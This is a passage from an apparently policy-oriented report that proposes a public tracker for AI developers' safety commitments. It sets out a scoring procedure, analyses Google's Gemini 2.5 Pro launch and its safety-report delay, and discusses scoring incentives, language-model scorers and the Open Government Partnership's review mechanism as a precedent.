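| Credit reports | Lenders | Lenders and debt collectors | The bureau, which often adopts the lender's answer | Yes, usually with a 30-day limit | Most bad items expire after seven years | A costlier loan, or none |
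| Bond ratings | Mostly the borrower | The borrower and public sources | The agency's analysts | The borrower can often shop for another rating | Upgrades and downgrades at any time | Higher interest |
| PolitiFact's meters | Readers, donors, advertisers and media partners | Reporters | PolitiFact's staff | No formal appeal | Ratings change with events, and errors get a public correction | Embarrassment |
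| TrialsTracker | Research grants | Trial sponsors, through a public registry | Software | The sponsor can correct its registry entry | An overdue entry stays until the sponsor reports | Publicity, and a fine in theory |
| Climate targets | Nobody pays for verdicts | The companies | Usually nobody | Not needed | Companies can let old targets vanish | Almost nothing |

The most important difference between the cases is whether an organisation can remove a bad entry from its record by saying nothing. Companies with climate targets usually can. AI developers are in much the same position, because they write their own promises, host the old versions and decide what to publish about the results.

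In most of these systems, whoever reached the verdict also hears any objection to it. SB 53 is the main exception because disputes go to court, but a court case can take years. The design below adds a panel that could rule on objections within weeks.

The systems also differ in how much their readers have at stake. A lender that ignores a past default may lose its own money, but an AI developer's customers rarely risk a similar loss by ignoring a broken commitment.

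### From promise to verdict

1. The tracker copies the developer's exact words and saves the page in two archives that the developer can't edit.
2. Before anyone knows the outcome, a scorer marks the promise as testable from public documents, testable only with inside evidence, or untestable. Untestable promises stay on the list but never get a verdict.
3. The tracker writes down what would count as keeping the promise, and by when. It sends this test to the developer, which has a month to object. If the promise has no deadline, the tracker sets a date after which it will call the promise "overdue", and a later one after which it will call it "broken".
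4. A researcher gathers the evidence in one file and notes where they looked, so others can check a finding of "no evidence".
5. Two people score the file without seeing each other's verdicts. The tracker publishes how often its scorers agree, corrected for chance.
6. The developer receives the draft verdict and has 30 days to reply, or 45 if it sends relevant new evidence.
7. If the scorers disagree, or the developer contests the verdict, three panellists decide. The tracker draws them by lot from a standing list to which industry groups and critics have each nominated half the names. Scorers and donors have no say.
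8. The tracker publishes the verdict, the reasons, the evidence and the developer's reply together.
9. Every later change goes into a public log that says whether the developer did something new or the tracker made a mistake.

The second and third steps have to come early because hindsight affects how people read a promise. A scorer who has just learned that a company did nothing can easily decide that "we would strongly consider a pause" was a firm commitment.

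*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is a good model for the eighth step. Its researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score. When a company updated its framework, the researchers rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency.

The work would be manageable for a small team. Suppose a tracker follows nine developers with 30 promises each, and two scorers each spend half a day on every promise. Scoring them all would take 270 working days, or more than a year of one person's time, not counting time spent on disputes. The tracker could start with ten promises per developer, which would take 90 days, as long as it publishes its rule for choosing them.

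### Was Gemini 2.5 Pro's "experimental" launch a release?

Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is a useful test of the design because the company and its critics agree on most of the facts. In the sixth White House commitment, Google had promised to report on its major new models, including the results of safety tests. At Seoul it made a similar promise and two other relevant ones. According to AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments, signatories would assess a model's risks before deploying it and explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments were involved.

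Copying from the original matters even for basic facts such as dates. TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both date the Seoul promises to February 2024, three months too early.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google launches Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for developers and paying subscribers |
| March 29 | Google announces free access for all Gemini users |
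| April 3 | Google's head of product for Gemini explains that the model has no safety report because it is experimental |
| April 16 | Google publishes a model card for the "preview" version, without results on dangerous capabilities |
| April 28 | Google adds details of specific safety evaluations |
| August 29 | Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its Seoul promises |

Tulsee Doshi, the product head, said Google used experimental launches to collect feedback and improve a model before its real launch, and would publish the card when the model went into production. Google had earlier released Gemini 2.0 Pro without a card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* states in a footnote that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only", apparently to explain why it has no card.

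The parliamentarians, whose letter the campaign group PauseAI published, replied that labelling a model experimental doesn't remove a safety obligation once the public can use it. They have the better argument. On launch day, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release". Four days later, Google said in a post reproduced by Android Authority (2025) that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". The benchmark scores in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also came from the experimental March model. If the experimental and preview versions were similar enough to share those scores, the experimental one needed a safety report too.

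However, neither promise included a deadline. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) says that when Google published the first card, it called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". The White House text doesn't require a report on the day of release, so a late one still counts.

The design would split the dispute into three entries. The first is the White House promise to publish a report. The April 16 card came 22 days after the release but lacked an important part of the promised content. The April 28 version came 34 days after the release. If the scorers found that this version covered the rest of the White House list, the verdict would be "kept, 34 days after release".

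That verdict depends heavily on the third step. If the tracker had set a 30-day limit in advance, Google would have broken its promise by four days, but it would have easily met a 60-day limit. Anyone who picks the limit now knows which verdict it will produce. If nobody set a limit beforehand, the tracker should report the length of the delay without calling it a broken promise.

The second entry covers the promise to explain the role of outsiders, on which Google did worse. Nolan and Kahn asked the company whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government's testers, and as of April 9 it had not answered. The updated card mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August Google told TIME that it had shared the model with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and also with the UK AI Security Institute, though only after the March launch in the institute's case.

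Silence is normally a poor reason to call a promise broken, but in this case Google had promised to explain. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls this an explicit violation. Google could answer that the Seoul text requires a description of its general process, which need not cover every model, and the panel would have to rule on that. On the plain wording, a verdict of "broken, then partly remedied on August 29" seems right. A tracker would have had a stronger case if it had asked Google about this in writing in April and given it 30 days to reply.

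The third entry is the promise to assess risks before deployment. Google says it did, and the first card lists evaluations under its safety framework but gives no results. Google did not involve the British institute before launch, but signatories promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so this doesn't show whether Google kept the promise. The verdict is "cannot be determined".

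The parliamentarians also asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model and to commit to a timetable for its reports. If Google did both, a tracker could settle the next such case by comparing the date of a model's public release with the date its report was published.

### A perfect score for saying little

A developer can avoid broken promises by making very few. Suppose developer A makes ten promises and keeps eight, while developer B makes two and keeps both. B has the better record if a tracker counts only the share of promises kept, but A does if the tracker compares both with a common list of 12 promises that it expects from any developer of powerful models.

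| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises expected | 12 | 12 |
| Promises made | 10 | 2 |
| Promises kept | 8 | 2 |
| Kept, as a share of those made | 80% | 100% |
| Kept, as a share of those expected | 67% | 17% |

The usual score is the share of promises kept, which discourages developers from making new ones. If B makes a third promise that it has a 90% chance of keeping, its expected score falls from 100% to 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 67%, or about 97%. If B is scored against the common list instead, the same promise raises its expected score from 17% to 24%.

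The common list has the opposite weakness. A broken promise scores zero, the same as no promise, so a developer loses nothing by promising all 12 and hoping for the best. A tracker could subtract *w* points for each broken promise. A new promise that the developer will keep with probability *q* then raises its expected score only if

*q* − *w*(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

With *w* = 1, a promise is worth making if the developer is more likely than not to keep it. With *w* = 3, the chance of keeping it has to exceed 75%. No value of *w* is obviously correct, so it would be better to publish the three counts (expected, made and kept) and let readers weigh them.

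The people who run the tracker must not mark a promise as broken if the developer never made it. They can mark it "no commitment" and ask the developer why it hasn't made one.

### Who writes the common list

A commitments record could start from existing lists. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) measures 13 organisations against four practices, such as sharing information about how people use their models. The OECD hosts companies' answers to a shared questionnaire, in which Google describes how it tests models before they leave development.

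Even a short list can contain errors. The Partnership on AI rates most of the field's progress on sharing usage information as "limited" in one summary of its results and "moderate" in another on the same page. With a correction log, readers could see which rating is right.

Whoever writes the list can skew the results without changing any verdict. Suppose developer A persuades the tracker to add three practices that A already promises and follows but B does not. A's score rises from 8 out of 12 (67%) to 11 out of 15 (73%), and B's falls from 17% to 13%. Large developers could favour practices that only they can afford, such as maintaining big security teams. Campaigners could add their own causes, as the Future of Life Institute did with its statement on superintelligence.

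A common list can also reward empty promises. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* concedes that a company can score well under its criteria by setting danger thresholds too high to be useful, or by hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence.

The safest first list would contain only promises that several competing developers have already made, since those are hard to call unreasonable. The Seoul commitments would supply most of them. For later additions, the tracker could require support from both halves of the panel list, publish who proposed each item, and freeze the list of promises for two years at a time. When the list changes, the tracker should score every developer once under both the old and new versions.

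### Language models as scorers

Software could do some of this work. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes "reliability tracking", in which AI would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would judge whether the person kept each promise on time. Readers would see an overall rating in their browser and could open it to examine or change the method. Forethought estimates that one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

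Forethought raises several problems with its own idea. People might delete statements that later look bad, so the software would have to track deletions too. They might also stick to boring statements. Unreliable people would have reason to attack the ratings, build rival tools or sue. And most readers might not care enough to look.

Forethought suggests scoring vague statements by averaging over their plausible interpretations. That might work for a pundit with thousands of predictions, but it would work poorly for AI developers' promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have given OpenAI a score between "kept" and "broken", which would reward ambiguous drafting. A panel can instead choose one interpretation and explain why.

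Language models already score some texts very well. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) used one to find speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. On 538 speeches, the model's agreement with a human coder was almost perfect (kappa of 0.95). On 190 speeches chosen because they were difficult, kappa fell to 0.68. Disputed promises are more like the difficult speeches.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) describes a closer test, in which language models and experts rated how well pairs of AI safety documents matched on topics such as red-teaming. The experts mostly agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by an average of one to two points on a five-point scale. The models had no detailed rubric or worked examples, which might have helped, and newer models may do better.

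Consistent bias is harder to deal with than occasional mistakes. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann and Faulborn (2025) had two models rate countries on how democratic they were. Both largely matched the experts, but when they erred, one was consistently too harsh and the other too generous. Combining their ratings reduced the problem, but nobody could know in advance which way a model would lean.

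*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) has three models vote on how complete a model card is, but a vote won't help if all three share a bias or if the search missed the relevant document.

A tracker of AI promises that uses language models to reach its verdicts has an extra conflict of interest, because the companies it judges also make the best models. Forethought describes a "flip test" that could detect favouritism. The tracker would give Claude the same evidence twice, once with Anthropic's name on it and once with OpenAI's, and see whether the verdict changed. The test isn't perfect, since a model might recognise a famous case without the name.

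For now, language models should search for promises, flag changed web pages and give a third opinion that can prompt the human scorers to look again. Before relying on models for more, a tracker could copy the set-up of *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which gave language models and three doctoral students the same written instructions for annotating texts from 13 political science articles. The tracker could then compare how much the models disagree with people to how much people disagree with each other.

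### How the Open Government Partnership judges governments

The Open Government Partnership is an international body whose member governments publish action plans for becoming more open. Its Independent Reporting Mechanism judges the promises in those plans and already follows several steps of the design.

When a government submits a plan, the Open Government Partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism first decides whether each commitment is verifiable as written. If a commitment isn't verifiable, its assessment ends. Otherwise, the mechanism rates the commitment's potential as unclear, modest or substantial, where "unclear" covers commitments that merely continue existing practice. According to the partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Procedures Manual* (2025), the mechanism later judges separately how far the government completed the commitment and what changed as a result.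 A government can therefore get full credit for completing a commitment that changed nothing, and readers can see both facts.

A researcher who can't find evidence must try at least twice to reach the responsible official, using two different methods such as email and telephone. If that fails, the report records both the missing evidence and the attempts. The mechanism treats an amendment made halfway through a plan as significant only if the new wording would receive a different rating. An AI tracker could use the same test to distinguish edits that only tidy the wording from those that weaken a commitment.

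Before publication, the government and a few civil society groups have 21 days to comment on the draft, with no extensions and no veto. The Open Government Partnership's *IRM Guidance on Commenting* (2021) sorts their comments by colour. Staff accept simple corrections (green), weigh and verify information that would change a rating (yellow), and refuse requests to delete sections or other people's views (red). Anyone can then comment publicly for 14 days.

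The early comments stay confidential. An AI tracker should not copy this, because readers need to see any argument that changed a verdict. The mechanism is also part of the partnership's own support unit, although it reports to an outside panel of experts. The panel's job is to oversee methods and quality, rather than to rule on an individual government's objection.

A careful assessment can also come too late to be useful. The mechanism opened its report on the American plan for 2022 to 2024 for public comment on December 9, 2025, according to an email forwarded by Howard (2025), in *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report for Public Comment*. That was almost eleven months after President Biden, whose administration had made the promises, left office. Daniel, in *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report*, a comment posted with the final version, pointed out that the next administration had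 already undone some of the plan's achievements. AI models go out of date even faster, so a tracker should publish evidence as it arrives instead of holding it until the verdict is ready.

The penalties are mild. A government that makes no progress on any commitment, or misses the partnership's minimum standards, can face a review of its standing. E Pluribus Unum's *Open Government Partnership IRM recommends US government revise approach* (2024) criticizes the partnership for restoring the United States to good standing after the first Trump administration submitted a new plan in 2019. The post treats the administration's secrecy as ample reason to have kept the country under review. If a government can clear an old failure by making a new promise, a negative assessment has little consequence.

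### Who could make a broken promise costly

Large buyers have some power that ordinary users lack. Meta, for example, used it when it hired only certified fact-checkers. Before signing a contract, a bank or government department could ask a developer to explain every recent "broken" verdict, without automatically excluding developers that have them.

Cyber insurers already act against customers who make false statements about their safeguards. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had falsely claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. An insurer that covers an AI developer could likewise ask the developer to confirm in writing that it is keeping particular promises, then check the answers against a tracker's evidence.

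The shareholder proposals at FedEx and Kraft Heinz are the best evidence that investors might act, but that evidence is thin. Investors will probably care most about promises that could lead to lawsuits or lost customers, and a tracker can help them by marking those promises.

Staff may have more influence, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Job candidates rarely have such inside knowledge, so a one-page record of a developer's promises could help them decide whether to accept an offer.

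Officials can also act on a record without going to court, by asking questions or deciding whom to inspect first. The British parliamentarians had no power to fine Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when TIME asked Google to respond to their letter, the company named the outside testers it had left out of its model card four months earlier.
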